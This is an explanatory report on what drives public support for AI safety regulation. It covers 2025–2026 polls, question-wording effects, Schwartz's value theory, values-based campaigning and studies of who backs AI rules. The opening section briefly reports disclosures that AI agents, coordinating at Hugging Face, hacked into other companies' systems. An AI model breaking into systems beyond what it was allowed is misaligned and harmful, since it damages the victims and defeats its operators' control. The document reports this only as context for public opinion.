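# What motivates public support for AI safety regulation, and whether shared values can build coalitions across causes

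## What would it mean for shared values to win support for AI rules?

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals usually include some mix of tests that developers must run before releasing a model, outside audits, legal liability for damage, and limits on what developers may build. A large majority of Americans support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Some supporters worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others worry about jobs or the use of AI in war.

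Events in 2026 brought the subject to a much wider audience. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step direction) had hacked into other companies' systems. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported on OpenAI's account of how agents coordinated in the best-known case, at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused some of its training runs, and on 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on safety.

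IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's terms as internal controls on each company's models, a company team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports. Advocates of regulation already want much of this, but the agreement has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, though its text leaves room for a later law. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

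Binding rules have been slow to follow, at least in American federal law. In early October, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters favored stricter regulation. It also reported calls for federal action from Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump. Despite this support, Congress had still not agreed on a law.

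Some campaigners in the third sector (charities, unions, faith bodies and other organisations that are neither government nor business) have a general theory about why broad sympathy produces so little and how to change that. OpenGlobalRights' *How values-based campaigns can unite diverse movements* argues that people choose which organisations to support based more on their values than on particular issues, yet most organisations focus on one issue and compete with the rest. If they appealed openly to the values their supporters share, they could build support for one another. The essay's example is the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, which wrote to its supporters during the country's debate on same-sex marriage because it thought the two causes rested on the same values.

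That essay is about human rights and the environment and does not mention AI. Applied to AI, the idea would be that a church, a nurses' union and an AI-safety group could all appeal to care for other people, and that each appeal would also help the others' causes, an effect campaigners call spillover. For this to win support for AI rules, people's values would have to be connected with their views on AI, appeals to those values would have to change something, and that change would have to provide what campaigners are short of, which may well not be agreement.

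### Agreement, salience and action

Agreement means that a person favours a policy when asked. Salience is how important the person thinks the issue is compared with other issues. Action means doing something about it, such as writing to a representative, going to a meeting, giving money or changing one's vote.

Many more people may agree with a bill than act on it. Suppose a constituency has 10,000 voters, and 8,000 of them tell a pollster they agree with a bill requiring outside audits of powerful AI models. Of those 8,000, 400 name AI as one of the three issues that matter most to them, 40 have written to their representative about the bill, and five would give up an evening for a meeting. If 60 people who expect work from a planned data centre write in against the bill, the representative will have heard from more opponents than supporters, even though 80% of voters agree with it.

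In this constituency, one supporter in 200 writes a letter. A campaign that raises agreement from 80% to 85% gains 500 supporters and, at the same rate, two or three letters. A campaign that changes nobody's opinion but doubles the share of supporters who write, to one in 100, gains 40 letters. Real campaigns are messier, and a representative may read polls as well as mail. But when someone claims that an appeal "works", it matters a lot which of the three outcomes they measured.

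Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but that AI ranks behind inflation and the economy among the issues they want politicians to work on. Because this ranking is relative, people can care more about AI every year even if it stays behind inflation. Navigator Research also found a growing wish for the president and Congress to prioritize AI.

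The outcomes can also come apart in an experiment. Crompton, Weinstein and colleagues (2014), in *No Cause is an Island*, a study for the Common Cause Foundation, which promotes values-based campaigning, gave members of a British survey panel short texts about a conservation charity or a disability charity. Some texts spoke of love for nature or equal treatment, some of financial benefits, and some of both. The choice of text made no detectable difference to people's attitudes, or to whether they intended to donate. It did make a difference to whether they intended to write to a member of parliament, volunteer or join a public meeting. Someone who had looked only at attitudes would have reported a failure. (Someone stricter would add that an intention to join a meeting is still not attendance.)

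Cooperation between organisations is also distinct from their members' views and values. A union's executive can sign a joint letter on AI without changing what its members think, and two groups whose members hold identical values may never contact each other.

### Ten values in a circle

People use the word "values" loosely in politics, but in the research behind values-based campaigning it usually has the meaning given by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three needs that every society must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of people with one another, and the survival and welfare of groups.

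The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so self-direction at the bottom is also next to universalism at the top.

| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
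| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
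| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Openness to change |

(Conservation here means keeping the social order as it is. Protecting nature belongs to universalism, which is a trap for anyone who reads this literature alongside that of environmental charities.)

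Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible. Achievement and power go together because someone who seeks personal success will often gain status along the way. Opposite values conflict, as achievement does with benevolence, because time spent getting ahead is not spent helping people in need. Among the four larger groups, self-transcendence opposes self-enhancement, and openness to change opposes conservation. As Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values*, people do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times.

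Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, reports support for the circle from 67 countries and more than 64,000 respondents, but most of the samples consisted of undergraduates or schoolteachers, and only 16 represented a whole nation or region. Dividing the circle into ten values is also partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, later divided it into 19 narrower values because they saw it as a continuum.

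If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, the correlation should weaken step by step around the circle, and be weakest or negative on the opposite side. Schwartz tested this using the answers of more than 35,000 Europeans asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As he expected, people who valued tradition and conformity agreed least, while people who valued universalism and hedonism tended to agree more.

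The same kind of prediction can be made about AI rules. If support for them comes from universalism, people who value benevolence should also tend to favour them, and people who value power and achievement should be less likely to. If support comes from security, people who value conformity and tradition should also tend to favour the rules, while those who value novelty and independence should be less likely to. Either motive is plausible for a policy with "safety" in its name, and a campaign built on care for others would suit supporters motivated by universalism better than those motivated by security.

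Some campaigners go further and claim that appealing to values on one side of the circle weakens the opposite values in whoever hears the appeal, the so-called see-saw effect. This claim needs separate evidence, because the circle describes how priorities line up across many people and doesn't show how one person's values change after reading a leaflet.

### Measuring values and computing a priority score

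Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures people's values indirectly, without using the word "values". It does so because asking people outright whether they value equality or wealth is a poor way to find out, and abstract lists of values confuse respondents with little schooling. The questionnaire briefly describes imaginary people, such as one who thinks everyone in the world deserves equal treatment and wants justice even for strangers (universalism), and another who wants to be rich and own expensive things (power). After each portrait, respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

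The version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, has 21 portraits, with three for universalism, which is broad, and two for each of the other nine values. He estimated that it takes five or six minutes to complete. A person's score for a value is the mean of their answers to its portraits.

Raw scores can be misleading because some respondents see themselves in nearly every portrait and others in hardly any, whatever their values. Schwartz therefore recommends a correction, such as subtracting each person's average over all 21 answers from each answer. The corrected scores show the relative importance of each value to that person, which Schwartz considers what matters because behaviour follows from trade-offs between values.

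Campaign researchers often squeeze the result into one number. Crompton and colleagues took each person's mean on the universalism and benevolence items and subtracted the mean on the power and achievement items:

priority score = mean(universalism and benevolence items) − mean(power and achievement items)

Suppose a respondent rates how closely each portrait resembles her, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). She answers the five universalism and benevolence portraits with 6, 5, 5, 4 and 5, a mean of 5, and the four power and achievement portraits with 2, 3, 4 and 3, a mean of 3. Her priority score is 5 − 3 = +2, which means she rates concern for others two points above her own status and success. Her neighbour gives lower ratings, with means of 4 and 2, but his score is also +2. Because the score is a difference, a habit of answering one point higher or lower throughout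 doesn't change it.

With six steps, the score can range from −5 to +5. Among the 1,890 panel members who filled in the questionnaire for Crompton and colleagues, it ranged from −3 to +5.

With only two or three portraits per value, people's answers to the portraits for a single value are often only loosely consistent. Schwartz mentions reliabilities as low as 0.40, where 1 would be perfect consistency. He attributes this to the questionnaire's design, since the portraits for a value cover different sides of it (wealth and authority, in the case of power). Students who took a longer version of the questionnaire twice, two or six weeks apart, gave reasonably stable answers, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.88. Pooling neighbouring values makes the measure steadier, which supports using a priority score that draws on nine portraits.

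The score leaves out six of the ten values, including security. Two people can both score +2 even if one cares above all about a safe and orderly country and the other barely thinks about it. This may be harmless for most charities, but it could hide a large part of what motivates people to support AI safety.

### Attitudes, interests, traits and party

An attitude is a view about a particular thing, such as a bill on AI audits, while a value applies across situations. Inferring values from attitudes can mislead researchers. Schwartz gives the example of a well-known survey battery that classed people as "materialist" partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When other researchers replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether inflation or unemployment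 was high at the time. The battery partly measured the state of the economy as well as people's values.

The same attitude can also come from different values. Schwartz observes that someone may put free speech first out of tolerance, or because he belongs to an intolerant fringe group and fears the government. So the fact that Sanders and Bannon both want federal action on AI is no evidence that they share values, and a coalition based on a shared demand may have nothing to do with the theory of values-based campaigning.

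Interests are what a person stands to gain or lose. An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators has an interest in AI rules, however much she values equality. So does a resident whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre. A campaign can win both over without appealing to their values.

A personality trait describes how someone tends to behave or feel, while a value describes what they think is important, so a shy person can still value adventure. Traits and values are only loosely related. Among 3,210 South Africans, scores on a sensation-seeking scale correlated at 0.37 with valuing stimulation, so most of the variation in each was unexplained by the other.

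Party identity, the sense of belonging to a political side, also overlaps with values, but more with some values than others. Schwartz compared Israeli students of nationalist, centrist and liberal leanings. Universalism averaged 3.45 among the nationalists and 4.33 among the liberals, while the nationalists scored higher on security by about as much. The two groups hardly differed on benevolence (4.56 and 4.70) or achievement. Turning these averages into rough priority scores gives about +0.5 for the nationalists and +1.1 for the liberals. The groups were small, with 30 nationalists and 47 liberals, and all were students in one country. Still, both groups scored above zero, and they differed much more on concern for strangers and nature than on kindness to people they knew. An appeal to "care for others" could mean either, and may sound partisan if it means the first but not the second.

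### What different studies can show

*AI and values* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2024) reports a survey of 1,025 German internet users in which those who prize achievement, novelty and pleasure were more positive about AI, while those who prize tradition were more negative. Values may shape these attitudes, but the correlation can't show that they do, and age may also play a part. In a large Italian sample that Schwartz describes, older people gave less weight to novelty and pleasure and more to tradition, and older people might be wary of a new technology for other reasons. The German survey also asked about accepting and using AI, which is a different question from regulating it. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users of AI in America want more regulation.

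A randomised experiment gives people different messages at random, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the messages. What the experiment shows depends on which messages it compares. Crompton and colleagues compared texts about care with texts about money and with mixed texts, and the texts about care did better than the other two. This could be because they raised people's willingness to act or because talk of money lowered it.

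In a message test, people rate several statements or choose between them, which shows what they find most convincing at that moment. Campaigns like these tests because they are quick. But even if a slogan won every round among the 8,000 supporters in the invented constituency, the representative might still receive only forty letters.

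## How many people want AI regulated, and how firmly?

In 2026, polls by universities, television networks and advocacy groups found that large majorities of Americans supported rules for AI. Some of the highest figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important.

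Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, choosing them at random from a national voter file and interviewing most of them by telephone. Forty per cent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, used a plainer version of this question and added a "not sure" option; 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. These results are consistent with an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, which found that majorities of both parties' voters favour stricter regulation.

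Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. An AP-NORC Center poll in October found that 64% of adults held this view, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same of protecting the country's workers, and about half said so of promoting innovation.

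The numbers fall when pollsters ask whether there is enough regulation already. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 people in early June for The Center Square, a news service, and found that only 45% of registered voters thought there was too little government regulation of AI. Another 23% thought the amount was about right and 13% thought there was too much, which leaves about a fifth with no view. The polls differed in date and sample, but their wording may also explain some of the gap. People need some idea of how much regulation exists to judge the amount, but they can say the government has done too little without knowing the law. Even in the second poll, more than three times as many voters thought there was too little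 regulation as thought there was too much.

### Agreeing, supporting and choosing

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path in AI development, has an interest in showing high support for regulation (TIME, *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). Its June 2026 poll, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is still useful because the institute asked about AI oversight in several ways and provided the full wording of every question. Researchers surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days through opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. They weighted the answers to match the electorate and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

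The highest figures came when the institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Support was lower when the institute asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. Seventy-one per cent supported mandatory safety tests before release, 65% supported a formal review process before release, and 59% supported federal national-security testing.

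Some of the difference could be due to agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they hear, out of politeness or because they haven't thought about it. Suppose one person in ten agrees with everything, and the other nine favour an off switch by 80% to 20%. Then 82% will agree that there should be an off switch, and 28% will agree that there shouldn't. A pollster who reads out only the first statement will overstate support slightly and won't learn that some people would have agreed with either. The institute's figures can't show how large this bias is, because its statements and its proposals were about different things, and an off switch may be more popular than a review process. To measure the bias, the institute would have to read half the sample the opposite statement.

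A forced-choice question deals with this problem by making people choose between opposed statements, but the result depends on which alternative they are offered. Voters in the institute's poll chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, where "no regulation" meant placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users. They chose formal review over a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%, required review over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

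The majority for regulation is smaller when the alternative is easier to defend. The institute leads with the 78%, but few people in Washington propose leaving everything to users. The 65% who prefer required to voluntary review is more relevant to the debate among American politicians, because the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Supporters of required review still outnumber supporters of voluntary review by nearly three to one.

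### The data centre that 57% would ban, or 38%

The institute also asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In one question, people chose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules. In another, the ban was worded the same way, but the alternative was to allow data centres with guardrails on their AI systems.

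When the choice was between the ban and data centres without rules, 57% of voters chose the ban, 21% chose the data centres and 22% were unsure. When the data centres came with guardrails, 38% chose the ban, 47% chose the data centres and 15% were unsure. The guardrails therefore added 26 points to support for data centres, a net 19 from the ban and seven from people who had been unsure.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. People who want no data centre on any terms will choose the ban both times, while people who would like a regulated data centre best, no data centre second and an unregulated one least will choose the ban only when the alternative is an unregulated centre. Both groups are answering sincerely, and neither 57% nor 38% is the "real" level of opposition. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac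 asked voters a simpler question in September, whether they would support or oppose an AI data centre in their community, nearly three-quarters opposed it.

The institute concludes that voters mainly oppose data centres without rules, but this is only partly right, since 38% chose the ban even when they could have had the rules. It is also unclear which rules persuaded the others, because the guardrails combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. If retraining persuaded them, their answers are little evidence of support for AI safety. The guardrails also don't cover noise or energy use, which Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy gave as reasons for local opposition.

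The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question that offered a ban, because only 47% of the whole sample chose the data centre there. They fit a third question, in which 73% chose regulated data centres and 6% chose unregulated ones, with no option to have none.

### Stopping, pausing or slowing down

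Answers vary even more on whether to halt AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another organisation that campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive.

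| What people could choose | Share for a halt | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| A stop until someone can evaluate safety, slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
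| The same ban as above, or mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| A complete stop, or a slower pace | "Very few" | CBS News |

People choose a halt much less often when they can choose something milder. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for the same ban dropped by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards, more than twice the effect in the data-centre question. People may also be readier to accept a halt that ends once developers show their systems are safe than an indefinite one. Campaigners for and against a pause can each quote an honest poll, but neither poll would show that a pause is most voters' first choice. In Quinnipiac's poll, slowing down was the most popular of four options, with 47%.

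A sponsor with a stake in the result can influence what readers take from a poll without inventing numbers, by choosing which policies to ask about, what alternatives to offer and what to put in the headlines. The AI Policy Institute headed one chart with the claim that every oversight measure it tested has over 65% support among Republicans, but the same report shows only 61% of Republicans favouring government-led safety standards. However, the support it measured doesn't look inflated. It found 71% support for mandatory safety testing, well below the 86% that Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found for independent standards.

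### What people choose when several things vary at once

Most poll questions describe a complete proposal, so a pollster can't tell which part of it people like. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) addressed this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

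Respondents first read a short, balanced text on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. (The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation follows a similar principle in its polls, showing people arguments for and against before asking what they think.) They then saw two proposals for regulating AI in that area, side by side. Each proposal had three features:

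- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- who would develop the rules, which was either government authorities or technology firms
- the level at which the rules would apply, which was either national or international

The three features had two versions each, which made eight possible proposals. A computer randomly picked two different proposals to show together. Respondents chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this three times for each of the three areas, which makes 18 proposals per person and 256,302 in all.

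The main measure is the marginal mean, which for the safety purpose is:

marginal mean of safety = number of safety proposals chosen ÷ number of safety proposals shown

If nobody cared about a proposal's purpose, this figure would be 50%. The other two features vary at random, so they can't explain a difference between safety and innovation. Government-led rules, for example, appear equally often with each.

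People preferred safety proposals to innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, about 56% to 44%. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about three points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin.

The 12-point difference somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same purpose. When both are safety proposals, one wins and one loses, so their win rate is exactly 50%. To win 56% overall, safety proposals must have won about 60% of their pairings with innovation proposals (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%).

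That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 80% to 19% that Fox News found when it asked American voters whether to put the public interest or innovation first. The seven-country sample explains some of the gap, because safety was less popular in some countries than in the United States. People in the experiment also had two other features to consider, and even an innovation proposal was a proposal to regulate AI. Many probably chose without much thought, since only about 61% passed a demanding attention check and people picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, whatever its content. The result for safety still holds, because the proposals' features were assigned at random, which cancels out the effect of order, and the people who passed the check had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample.

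The small preference for government is less certain. It was four points stronger in the second area people considered, and three points stronger in the third, than in the first. Since it averaged only about three points across all three areas, people may have had hardly any preference when they first saw the question.

None of the proposals in the experiment would have left AI unregulated, so it can't show how many people want rules at all. Lundgren and Tallberg separately asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, although this may be inflated because people tend to agree with statements they are given. On average, people rated even the less popular features, including rules developed by technology firms, above the neutral midpoint of 4. So someone who agrees that AI "requires regulation" may be content with rules that most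 AI-safety campaigners wouldn't count as regulation.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
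| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

The results for India need particular care because few people with little schooling join online panels there. The survey company gave those who took part extra weight, up to 17 times that of an average respondent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis, applying the weights changes whether the preference for safety is statistically significant at the usual threshold in both India and China.

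Support for international rules comes from five countries that don't include the two leading AI powers. Fox News also found no clear American preference, with 51% of voters wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanting it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The AI Policy Institute found more support for coordination, 55% to 26%, but it asked about working with allies on standards, not with other countries in general, and it didn't make people choose between coordination and independence. A campaign for an international treaty on AI can't count on the same bipartisan majority as a campaign for safety tests.

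People's views varied less by area of use than by country. They preferred safety to innovation to about the same degree in the workplace, policing and warfare. But they had no clear preference between government and firm rules for the workplace, and they favoured international rules most strongly for warfare.

### Has opinion changed?

Concern was already high in 2023, well before the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July of that year the AI Policy Institute found 62% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, and 21% more excited. By June 2026 the institute's figures were 56% and 18%. It had switched from YouGov to a different supplier of respondents, so the six-point fall may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of a surge in concern. In the 2023 poll, 72% wanted to slow AI down, and 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, with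 14% against.

Other pollsters have recorded modest increases in concern. Reuters and Ipsos found 68% concerned about the growing use of AI in 2023 and 73% in 2026, according to Konduparty. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September, after heavy news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents, the figure was 53%. The warnings didn't lead more people to expect harm in their own lives, though they may have changed what people feared or how much they cared.

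The trend in fear of losing control of AI is less clear. Reuters and Ipsos found it flat between August 2025 and October 2026, but according to a claim based on Seismic Foundation data, it fell from 67% to 36%. A fall that large would be remarkable while other worries held steady or grew. The figures show a real fall only if the foundation asked similar samples the same question both times.

Pollsters word questions about this fear very differently. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% thought that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Someone could believe this about the job market without expecting machines to escape human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 33%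 chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity and 52% chose people using AI to do harm. The difference doesn't mean that opinions changed, since respondents could be worried about both dangers when answering the first question but had to pick one in the second.

A drop from 67% to 36% is smaller than the difference between those two Quinnipiac results, so a change in wording could easily produce it. Unless both figures come from the same question, they are not evidence against the flat trend from Reuters and Ipsos.

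### Where AI ranks among other issues

Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a poll in which 81% of voters said that anyone running for president in 2028 should have a clear plan to regulate AI and protect jobs, rating this either essential or important. This doesn't show how high AI ranks among voters' priorities, because they could call any number of other plans essential too. The question also combined AI rules with jobs, so someone who cares only about jobs could have given the same answer.

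AI ranks low when people have to choose their most important issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 6% listed AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Navigator Research also found that AI ranks behind inflation and the economy. The Argument's poll came before the warnings about rogue agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so AI may rank higher by now, but it would have to rise a long way to match the cost of living.

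In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% of all voters thought this but left AI out of their two top issues. So only about 2% of voters expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but voters who expected extinction seem hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority.

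The title of Jain's piece overstates the case by suggesting that these voters don't care. A list of two issues leaves out a voter's third priority, and someone may rank AI low because they think politicians can't do anything about it. Fox News found that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, largely unchanged since 2023. Some people may also give extinction as an answer without believing it the way they believe rents will rise.

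Another reason may be that the risks of AI feel more distant than a problem like inflation, which people notice every time they shop. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40.3% of Americans saw generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% saw it as that risky for themselves.

Many voters also haven't connected AI with their existing political loyalties. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released five weeks before the midterm elections, registered voters said which party would do a better job on each of seven issues. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the six longer-established issues, which included health care and the economy.

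## What distinguishes people who want regulation from those who do not?

Many voters haven't yet connected AI with a party, so party alone is unlikely to explain why some people want AI regulated and others don't. Researchers have also tested age, income, personality, values, trust, fear of AI and experience of using it. Several of these explain a little, but none explains much. Even the studies that combine many of these factors leave about 80% to 95% of the variation in people's answers unexplained. This is partly because most people favour rules, which leaves little disagreement to explain, and partly because a single survey question measures an opinion only roughly.

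### Fear of AI and opinions of the rules

Perceived risk is one of the more consistent predictors of support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who considered AI a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, ideology and trust. When choosing between proposals, they also preferred safety to innovation by a wider margin, as did people who found AI's effects on society hard to predict and people who expected AI to affect them personally.

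Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, studied how such beliefs fit together. They used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, about 90% of whom thought there should be legal requirements for AI. To these data they fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables such as age, fear of AI and support for rules. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries together gives the probability of any complete set of answers:

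P(all answers) = P(answer 1 | its parents) × P(answer 2 | its parents) × …

In the German network, an arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI regulation, and another runs from that opinion to support for legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from fear to support, so once you know what someone thinks of the EU's planned rules, knowing how afraid they are tells you almost nothing more about whether they want legal requirements.

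Fear of losing control of AI is associated with wanting stricter rules, but it makes little difference to whether people want rules at all, because nearly everyone does. According to the network, 48% of those who strongly feared losing control thought the EU's rules were too weak, compared with 17% of those who had no such fear. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were too weak and 73% among those who thought they were too strict. If fear affects support only through people's views of the EU's rules, about 91% of the most fearful and 88% of the least fearful want legal requirements.

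The method can't establish that the arrows represent causes. An algorithm searches for a diagram that fits the answers without using too many arrows, and often several diagrams fit equally well with some arrows reversed. For example, a chain from fear to opinion to support makes the same statistical predictions as a chain from support to opinion to fear. Cremaschi and colleagues settled some directions in advance by forbidding arrows from opinions about AI to demographics or voting intention. Even so, their network has an arrow from education to age, which can't be causal because education doesn't change a person's age.

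People's support for legal requirements could easily shape their opinion of the EU's rules, rather than the reverse. Someone who dislikes regulation in general may call the EU's rules too strict for that reason, and only 23% of the sample had heard of them. It would take a randomised experiment to show whether fear causes support.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinion of the EU's rules explains 32.9% of the variance in support, followed by voting intention with 13.4% and media exposure with 12.3%. With 90% in favour, the total variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When people are grouped by their opinion of the EU's rules, the variance between the groups' support rates, weighted by group size, is only about 0.004, or less than 5% of the total. The 32.9% therefore seems to be a share of the variance that the whole network explains, which would be only about 14% of the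 total.

### Personality, altruism and caution

The largest sample comes from the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a long-running survey that recruits people from the electoral roll. Between late 2018 and mid-2019, 47,951 adults rated their support for "strict regulation limiting the development and use of Artificial Intelligence" from 1 to 7. They also rated how accurately 24 short statements described them, four for each of six personality traits.

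The researchers tested the traits in a single regression, controlling for age, sex, religion and many other characteristics. Support for strict regulation was higher among agreeable people, who tend to be warm and cooperative (a standardised coefficient of 0.058), people prone to anxiety and low moods (0.024), and people with little interest in wealth or status (0.022). It was lower among people open to new experiences (−0.050). Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference.

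These effects are tiny. A coefficient of 0.058 means someone one standard deviation more agreeable than average scores 0.058 standard deviations higher on support. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With 48,000 people, even a difference this small is statistically significant. All six traits together explained 1.6% of the variation in support, and adding the demographic characteristics raised this to just over 5%.

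Agreeable people and those uninterested in status were more supportive of regulation, as one would expect if people wanted AI regulated out of concern for others, and the researchers suggest this reading. But anxious people were also more supportive, and people who enjoy novelty were less so, which suggests that caution is a motive. The New Zealand data fit both motives about equally well, and neither explains much of the difference in support. The survey took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released and didn't explain to people what AI was.

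Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, found the same combination more recently, using a question closer to AI safety. In September 2023 they asked 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany whether they supported "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. Nearly two-thirds did in each country. Support was higher among people who said they were willing to share with others without expecting anything in return (coefficients of 0.13 in Spain and 0.11 in Germany) and lower among people who were willing to take risks (−0.13 and −0.10).

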